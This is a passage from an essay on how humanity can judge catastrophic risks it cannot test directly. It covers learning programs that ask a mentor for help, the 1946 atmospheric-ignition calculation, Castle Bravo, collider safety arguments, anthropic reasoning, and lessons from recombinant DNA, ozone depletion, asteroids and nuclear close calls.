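Plaut and colleagues then proved that the program can succeed under two further conditions. The first, which also holds in the impossibility proof, is "local generalization", meaning that when advice that was safe in one situation is used in another, any loss of safety is at most proportional to the difference between the situations. The second is that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is not too complicated by a standard measure in learning theory. The program mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's rule, but asks for help when a situation is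 too unlike those it has asked about before. Its errors in familiar situations are then small, and few enough that the total extra risk shrinks to zero.

One version of this guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each new situation after seeing what the program has done. Mathematicians often prove guarantees this way because a method that works against the worst possible opponent also works when there is none. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), likewise lets an adversary choose the mentor's rule at the start. But the adversary must respect local generalization, so it cannot place a deadly situation right beside a safe one.

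The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the extra risk after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature and a million rounds, this gives an extra risk of 1 percent, and the learner asks questions in about 10 percent of rounds. With ten features, the extra risk is 52 percent, and the learner asks questions in 72 percent of rounds. Real situations have far more than ten features, although a good description may need only a few of them.

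A more basic difficulty for humanity is that no mentor has already learned which technologies a civilisation can survive. People can ask experts, but the experts have not seen the outcome either. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration with childhood, when parents let a child risk a broken arm but protect the child from a broken neck. Parents can do this because they already know which activities could cause the worse injury.

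In 2026, Liaw and Plaut studied a program that learns without a mentor. As Plaut describes their work, the program can always decline to act, which is safe but earns nothing. It begins with situations like those in its training and gradually tries less familiar ones, staying within a region where its errors cannot do too much harm. They proved that its average regret falls to zero if situations arrive at random and the reward never drops suddenly from one situation to a slightly different one. This approach would work for a hiker in fog approaching a slope that steepens gradually, but not for one approaching a cliff.

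## Replacing the test with a calculation: bombs, colliders and the record of survival

The builders of the first atomic bomb and the large particle colliders could not start with a small version they knew they would survive, or ask someone who already knew the answer. If the worst theory about their machines was true, a single use could have destroyed the Earth. In both cases physicists calculated what would happen, decided it was safe, and went ahead.

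### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer led a meeting of physicists at Berkeley on the design of nuclear weapons. Edward Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in air that hot might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air next to them until its nitrogen fused too. If this continued, the whole atmosphere would burn. The hydrogen in seawater might also fuse in this way.

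Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who became head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could call the disaster impossible. This was still true in July 1945, when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

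Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. If the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature, the fire can spread. Otherwise, it goes out.

They did not know how much energy the air would gain from fusion, so they deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, that each fusion would release as much energy as the most productive reaction they considered likely, and that all this energy would go into heating other nuclei. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 a little above 100 billion degrees, where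 the air would still lose about 60 percent more energy than it gained.

No bomb could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature, so the argument did not rest on the seemingly small factor of 1.6 alone. The reaction could sustain itself only in a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Making that much air that hot would take all the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, and the Trinity bomb had fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger fireball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away more energy.

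The calculation covered only the kinds of burning the three physicists had thought of. They conceded a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind might keep itself going. They also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", and that more work was highly desirable.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know, according to Wiescher and Langanke. The team found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater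 contains. It would also require a bomb that released 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the largest explosion anyone has set off.

The accelerator experiments were survivable trials, since a beam of nitrogen nuclei cannot ignite the atmosphere, and they could supply the number that the calculation needed. Häfele had objected that testing the parts of a reactor misses how they interact. That objection has less force here, because air is much the same everywhere and the physicists only had to compare one energy gain with one energy loss.

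Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the Manhattan Project with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which its scientists checked it. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the calculation, and the people doing it wanted the bomb for their country. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed one team to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to work through the problem independently.

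### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons and a measured yield of 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to take part in the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert, but according to Ord the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the full explanation of the error is still secret.

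Fallout reached several inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

Ord sees Bravo as a reason to distrust the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. Scientists at the same laboratory made a serious mistake about the same kind of physics, even though they had worked on the problem longer and knew more. He thinks people deciding whether to risk the atmosphere should have demanded less than a 1 percent chance of a major error, and he doubts the physicists of 1945 could have promised that.

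According to *Castle Bravo*, a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), the test's yield "was not a total surprise". The commanders had asked the designers for an upper limit as well as a best estimate, and the yield was more than twice the best estimate but within the upper limit. A message sent eleven days before the test warned that the yield could be about as large as it turned out to be, and the head of the scientific group had kept aircraft at a distance suited to an even bigger explosion.

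A different mistake harmed the islanders. The forecasters had not adequately accounted for fallout from the stratosphere, where most of the radioactive debris went. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the atolls would have been contaminated even if the bomb had performed as designed.

This partly answers Ord, because the 1946 report also relied on upper limits instead of best estimates. But the fallout forecast is a worse precedent than the yield forecast. A generous margin protects against errors in the quantities a calculation includes, but not against processes it leaves out. The 1946 report could have left out such a process, as its last page admitted.

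Bravo was terrible for the people exposed to its fallout, but humanity survived and learned from it. American commanders made the danger zone around the test site ten times larger, and weapon designers made lithium-7 a standard fuel. Nobody could have made similar corrections after igniting the atmosphere.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

The same difficulty arose again around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Critics raised three possibilities. The collisions might produce a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. Or they might cause "vacuum decay", in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed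 of light, destroying everything it reaches.

The collider physicists had evidence that the bomb designers lacked, because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with far more energy than any collider can reach. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983 to show that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay. If cosmic ray collisions were dangerous, the Moon should no longer exist.

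The comparison has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris moves fast and might pass straight through without doing any harm. Two beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost at rest, which would have much longer to react with the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how one team of physicists closed the gap for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and some would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be happening often. The team concluded that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran, the limit that Kent criticised as too lenient.

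In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a study of whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider could endanger the Earth. Each of their arguments matters only if the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have left similar charged black holes trapped in the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If it lost its charge as well, it would grow either too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or so quickly that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, many of which are very old.

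Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded only that there was no significant risk. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned chances below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That is less than the chance of picking one particular grain of sand at random from all the world's beaches twice in a row. The figure may be a correct result of the physics, but nobody should be that confident in the conclusion, because physicists make mistakes far more often.

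### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were flawed:

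0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The real risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the total would hardly have changed. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the risk given a flaw at 1 in 1,000, which raises the total to about one in a million.

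One statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers are flawed enough that they would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The chance of error also grows with the length of an argument. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

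A calculation can be wrong in its arithmetic, its model or its underlying theory. An arithmetical mistake destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model of Castle Bravo left out the lithium-7. Lord Kelvin was relying on an incomplete theory when he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, which was about a hundred times too low. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies heat inside the Earth.

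The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept the experiment if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If one such safety argument in 10,000 contained a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They consider it overly bold to assume this without further argument, and they call for more analysis before physicists rely on the safety report.

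However, a flaw in a proof of safety does not create a danger. Even if the strangelet calculation contained a mistake, a disaster would still require strange matter to be more stable than ordinary matter, and the collider to make a lump of it with the right charge. Without the proof, people must rely on how plausible those conditions seemed beforehand, and physicists and critics may disagree about that by many orders of magnitude. The formula includes a term for this estimate but cannot determine its value.

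One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. A collider is different because somebody had proposed a specific way it could cause a catastrophe.

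Extra arguments help if they are independent. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument reduce the risk in this way, like a backup control rod, but arguments can share a weakness, just as backups can.

### What the Earth's survival shows

The early arguments from cosmic rays did not account for the selection effect where they relied on the Earth's own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, asked readers to imagine that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. The few observers in such a universe would live in regions that had escaped so far. They could look back on billions of years of safety, as people on Earth do, and still have very little time left.

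For most feared disasters, scientists can avoid the problem by studying objects that people do not depend on. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole, astronomers would still be alive to notice the black hole's gravity and the missing planet. Old stars and the planets around them provide the same kind of evidence. This test does not work for vacuum decay, which travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them.

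Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for a clue in the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike at random and the average time between them is τ, a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, about 1 region in 400 would last 6 billion years, but only about 1 in 9,000 would last 9.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth.

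They combined this formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. If disasters came more often than once every 2.5 billion years on average, the chance of finding oneself on a planet that formed as late as the Earth would be less than 5 percent. At one disaster every 1.1 billion years, the chance would fall to 0.1 percent. They concluded that such disasters strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven safety review had suggested that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

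In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent identifies a mistake in the argument. An asteroid or a black hole cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so such disasters are no more likely to destroy planets that form late, and the Earth's formation date is not evidence of how common they are. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not planets had formed there.

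Two of Kent's other objections also apply to the revised version. On more cautious assumptions, natural collisions outnumber the collider's by a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion per year. Kent also denied that one in a trillion is obviously small enough. That risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year if only the 6 billion people alive are counted, but 500 if Sagan's 500 trillion future people are counted.

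When Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect, the Brookhaven collider had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument, as Ord and colleagues observe. This supports their claim that experts miss serious flaws. It also suggests that a flawed safety argument need not mean much danger, because the conclusion still held once the flaw was corrected. But a few such cases cannot show that the risk of disaster when an argument is flawed is below 1 in 1,000.

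### The anthropic shadow

In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom applied the selection effect to the history of natural disasters. A catastrophe that would have prevented humans from evolving cannot appear in humanity's recent past, however common such catastrophes are. They called this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the idea with a single event, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance that it happens and Q the chance that humans survive it. Take 1,000 planets like the Earth, with P at 50 percent and Q at 10 percent:

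| History | Planets | Planets with people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 500 |
| Eruption | 500 | 50 |

Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9 percent, will find traces of an eruption. Anyone who took that share as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If P is the probability of an eruption and Q is the probability of surviving one, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier and Q approaches zero.

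The anthropic shadow biases risk estimates only for dangers whose main evidence is the Earth's own past. Craters on the Moon record asteroid impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them, and Tegmark and Bostrom note that astronomers have measured the frequency of impacts and supernovae without this bias.

Critics deny that people should correct for the shadow at all. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that unobservable histories do not bias estimates of risk in the way the shadow's proponents claim. A variation on the example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that P is equally likely to be 50 percent or 5 percent, and that people find no trace of an eruption.

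On the ordinary calculation, a history without an eruption has a probability of 50 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second. The chance that P is the higher figure therefore falls from 50 percent to 50/(50 + 95), or about 34 percent. Q does not affect this result, because it applies only if an eruption occurs.

Someone who corrects for the shadow considers only planets with survivors. Among those, the probability of a clean record is 91 percent if P is high and 99.5 percent if P is low. Because these probabilities are so close, the record provides almost no evidence about P, and the chance that P is high falls only to 48 percent.

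The ordinary calculation is right if dangerous and safe planets exist side by side. If there were 1,000 of each, 500 dangerous planets and 950 safe ones would have a clean record, so 34 percent of the people with such a record would live on dangerous planets. The correction does not account for dangerous planets producing fewer observers. The philosopher John Leslie made a related point with a story about a prisoner whom fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

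Defenders of the shadow have a better case if the danger comes from a law of nature, because then either every planet is dangerous or every planet is safe. In a large enough universe, some observers will survive either way. Asking what share of observers would see a clean record gives 48 percent, while giving more weight to a universe with more observers gives 34 percent. Philosophers disagree about which rule is correct.

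The same uncertainty affects the doomsday argument, which holds that a person's position among all the people who will ever live is evidence that humanity will end early. *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds no such evidence in the basic case. The present date rules out worlds that would already have ended, but gives no further reason to expect this one to end soon.

The dispute matters less for dangers that people have created, because the record is too short to be very reassuring on either view. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the chance of a terminal nuclear war had been 3.6 percent every year, humanity would still have had a 5 percent chance of surviving this long. Even someone who gives survival its full weight as evidence can therefore confidently rule out only quite high risks. Learning more requires examining what went wrong during those years more closely.

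## Learning from smaller failures and near misses

Humanity has survived many failures that fell short of extinction. Some writers think this experience protects people better than foresight does, and that trying to prevent every disaster in advance would make people less safe.

### Wildavsky on trial without error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people usually become safer by making mistakes and learning how to recover from them. He was attacking the economist David Pearce's proposed rule that nobody may introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. Wildavsky called this rule "trial without error".

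Wildavsky had already criticised the rule in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began. He argued that nobody can know how a new thing will turn out, so the rule forbids everything new and would have forbidden the steam engine. It also leaves faults uncorrected, because first models are rarely reliable and engineers find out what is wrong by using them. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, since someone has to rule out one imagined danger after another.

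The expense matters because Wildavsky thought wealth itself protects people. It pays for doctors, better food and stronger buildings, which help against dangers nobody predicted. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, he wanted every safety regulation to save more people than it killed. One of his examples, quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, compares the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed about 65 people, with a slightly weaker one that killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year. Wealth explains only part of the difference, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city.

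Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they have appeared. In his book chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation is the better strategy only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to stop it and how much effort that takes, and then act on what they know. He thought that people who try to anticipate a danger and fail "can always resort to resilience".

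The word "always" is wrong for terminal failures, but Wildavsky did not deny that they exist. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In his letter, he likewise recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest after they occur. He objected that people can imagine endless disasters and cannot tell beforehand which few are real.

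He was right that terminal failures are difficult to identify in advance. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that humanity could also end slowly and indirectly, through a combination of trends that do not look terminal individually. But people cannot rely on recovering from a terminal failure just because they cannot identify it. Suppose that one of 100 new technologies would kill everyone, and nobody knows which. Trying them all would be fatal, however resilient people were, and forbidding them all would sacrifice the benefits of the other 99. People would therefore have a strong reason to look for a safe way to identify the fatal one.

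Resilience can also keep a disaster from causing extinction. Liu and colleagues treat existential risk as the product of a hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure to it. Stored food, for example, would make people less vulnerable to anything that ruined the world's harvests, whether a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. They could stockpile it without predicting which of these would happen.

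### Fuller on recovery

The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further than Wildavsky. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate all of humanity, but are strong enough to recover from any error they might make in the normal advance of science and technology. In an earlier IEET essay, he wrote that a disaster that kills a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone.

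Fuller therefore wants people to plan for the aftermath. His model is the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who asked how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter or half of the world's population. Fuller suggests that the survivors might even have an advantage, because they could learn from the civilisation before them, much as countries that industrialised late could do so faster by learning from earlier ones. He adds that such preparations are useful even if the disaster never comes, and gives the example of the internet, which he traces to a network designed to survive a nuclear attack. However, the engineers who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to let researchers share computers.

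Unlike Wildavsky, Fuller denies that people can cause a terminal failure, at least with a weapon or through ordinary research. He offers little evidence for this claim, which amounts to a forecast about every weapon anyone will ever build. His view of partial disasters is better supported. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. But nobody knows whether civilisation would recover from the sudden loss of half the world's population, let alone 99 percent. The survivors of a worldwide collapse would also be unable to buy machines from more industrialised countries, as countries that industrialised late could.

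### Strict precautions first

Morone and Woodhouse take a position between Wildavsky's and Bostrom's. They argue that ordinary trial and error works well when the effects of an error are bearable and clear evidence of it arrives soon. When either condition fails, they recommend changing the situation until trial and error becomes possible again, rather than giving in to the temptation to abandon it and rely on analysis.

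Regulators begin with precautions strict enough to make errors bearable. They might contain the effects of an accident, ban the riskiest uses or limit the scale of the activity. They then test the suspected dangers, giving priority to the worst, and watch what happens in practice. As evidence arrives, they relax or tighten the precautions. If evidence would come too slowly, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it needed enriched uranium quickly.

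This method allows for the possibility that some failures are terminal, but it does not require anyone to identify them with confidence at the start. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify the first precautions, and tests then help separate real dangers from imaginary ones. The method depends on people finding effective precautions before they know exactly what they are guarding against.

### Recombinant DNA

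Morone and Woodhouse found that research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to their ideal. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Some of his colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 scientists voluntarily suspended the types of experiment that seemed most dangerous.

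The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976, after an international conference at Asilomar in California. The rules banned six classes of experiment and graded the others by possible hazard. For the more hazardous work, scientists needed laboratories with air locks and equipment to decontaminate the air. They also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in case the physical barriers failed.

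For an epidemic to occur, a bacterium would have to escape and establish itself, and its added genes would have to make it dangerous. Scientists tested these steps separately. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Researchers also took samples from 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the strain. In another experiment, scientists tried to create a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus would have. Critics replied that this one combination had opened a new route to disease.

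The NIH gradually relaxed its rules from 1978, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this success to the nature of the problem, which allowed scientists to contain the organisms and test the worst cases. Engineers could not do this with a meltdown in a large reactor.

The reassuring evidence mostly concerned one weakened strain of bacteria and did not apply to every use of gene splicing. In a case Bostrom cites, Australian researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal by splicing in a gene. The early experiments also turned out to pose little danger, so they never tested whether the containment would have held if one of them had created a deadly organism.

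### Ozone depletion

Nobody could run a contained trial of ozone depletion, because the chemicals responsible spread through the whole atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

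As Morone and Woodhouse explain, ozone levels vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, so most scientists doubted they could detect human damage before about 5 percent of the ozone was gone. They therefore checked the theory one step at a time. Weather balloon measurements showed CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, with only traces at the highest levels, where light should have broken them down. Laboratory experiments confirmed that ultraviolet light releases chlorine from CFCs. Measurements from aircraft and balloons also showed more hydrochloric acid in the upper atmosphere than lower down, as the theory implied.

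In 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays but allowed the chemicals in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace. Morone and Woodhouse describe this as a way to gain time for more research. Over the next few years the danger appeared to shrink. A National Research Council report in 1979 predicted an eventual loss of about 16.5 percent of the ozone, but by 1983 the estimate was only 2 to 4 percent.

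In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. The computer models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. Scientists had confirmed each step they knew about, but like the forecasters of Castle Bravo's fallout, they had missed a process that made the damage much worse.

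The discovery of the ozone hole alarmed governments. In 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which they later strengthened to phase out CFCs. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel forecast that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds containing bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought the world would then have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before scientists were prepared for it.

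### Organisations that cannot afford an error

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few serious failures. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini gave American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers as examples. Their managers could not rely on ordinary trial and error, because they might not get another chance after the first serious error.

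La Porte and Consolini found that these organisations changed how they worked as the pressure rose. In quiet periods, people followed written procedures and obeyed their superiors. When many aircraft were landing at once, the people with the relevant skills took charge, whatever their rank. Crews had rehearsed specific responses to emergencies. The organisations also rewarded people for reporting errors, including their own, so that others could learn from slips that had done no harm.

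They therefore used trial and error on small mistakes to prevent large ones. They also learned from disasters that earlier crews had suffered. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954, and much of what later crews knew about safe flying came from accidents like these. Humanity has no past existential disasters to learn from.

It is also unclear how widely other organisations can copy this success. Researchers selected these organisations because they had avoided disaster, so the studies do not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Morone and Woodhouse discuss La Porte's view that the managers of many risky technologies must try to avoid all errors. Morone and Woodhouse regard air traffic control as an exception, because controllers have nearly complete information and things can go wrong in only a limited number of ways.

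### Asteroids

People can learn more about asteroid impacts from smaller versions than they can about most other existential risks. NASA gives these rough figures for how often asteroids of different sizes hit the Earth:

| Diameter | Average interval | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 1 year | A bright fireball |
| 25 metres | 100 years | An explosion in the air that can injure people below |
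| 140 metres | 20,000 years | Mass casualties across a city or region |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | Worldwide devastation |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed nobody.

The frequency of small asteroid impacts alone would be a poor guide to the frequency of large ones. Someone who extended the trend from only 25-metre and 140-metre asteroids would expect a 10-kilometre one to hit about once in 10 billion years, a hundred times less often than NASA estimates. Astronomers avoid this mistake because they can also study old craters and count large asteroids through telescopes.

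Astronomers have found more than 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre across, and none of these is likely to hit the Earth in the next century. They can calculate the path of each known asteroid instead of relying on averages. Asteroids therefore come close to meeting Wildavsky's strict conditions for preferring anticipation to resilience, provided people also know how to stop one.

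In September 2022 NASA tested deflecting an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kilograms, hit Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, and neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose a pair because even a tiny change in Dimorphos's speed would noticeably alter the time it took to complete an orbit. The crash shortened the orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, and NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds.

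Debris flew backwards from the crater and pushed Dimorphos forwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket, so the asteroid gained about 3.6 times the momentum that the spacecraft alone would have given it. Scientists could not have calculated this figure reliably beforehand, because it depends on what the asteroid is made of. Even after the impact, they had to assume a mass for Dimorphos to calculate the figure, and the European Space Agency launched the Hera probe in 2024 to measure the mass directly.

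Engineers can use the same physics to calculate how a crash would affect an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. A body 10 kilometres across would have roughly 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same crash would change its speed by only one 300,000th as much. Deflecting it would take much heavier spacecraft or nuclear explosives, and probably decades of warning. It might also throw off more or less debris than Dimorphos did. DART removed a large uncertainty about deflecting small asteroids, but engineers would need more tests before relying on the method for a large one.

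### Nuclear close calls

Accidents and false alarms involving nuclear weapons are also survivable trials, but their lessons are harder to interpret. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm system at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, so a klaxon there sent pilots to aircraft armed with nuclear missiles. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

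The political scientist Scott Sagan tells this story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which uses the history of such incidents to challenge optimistic conclusions drawn from studies like La Porte and Consolini's. The organisations that handled nuclear weapons had strict discipline and many backups, but they still had dangerous accidents, which were sometimes caused by the backups themselves.

The US military did learn from several incidents, but each change dealt with a known cause and could not rule out a new one. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the air force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. In November 1979 data from a training exercise made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack, so the military built a separate site for such exercises. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the computers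 display another false attack.

Close calls can also help people estimate the risk of war. The calculation requires the number of close calls and the chance that each would lead to nuclear war. Suppose there have been ten serious ones in 81 years:

| Chance that each leads to war | Average annual risk | Chance of surviving all ten without war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 0.06% | 95% |

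Historians can count the incidents, though sometimes only decades later. Arkhipov's refusal to fire the torpedo in 1962 did not become widely known until 2002. But an estimate of the risk of nuclear war depends just as much on the chance that an incident would have led to war, which nobody can measure. Even a good estimate would not give the risk of a terminal failure.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches and reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and reported a malfunction. An optimist can say that human judgement worked as a safeguard, while a pessimist can reply that the satellites failed and that another officer might have believed them. Both are right, so anyone who counts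 the safeguard that worked should also count the one that failed.

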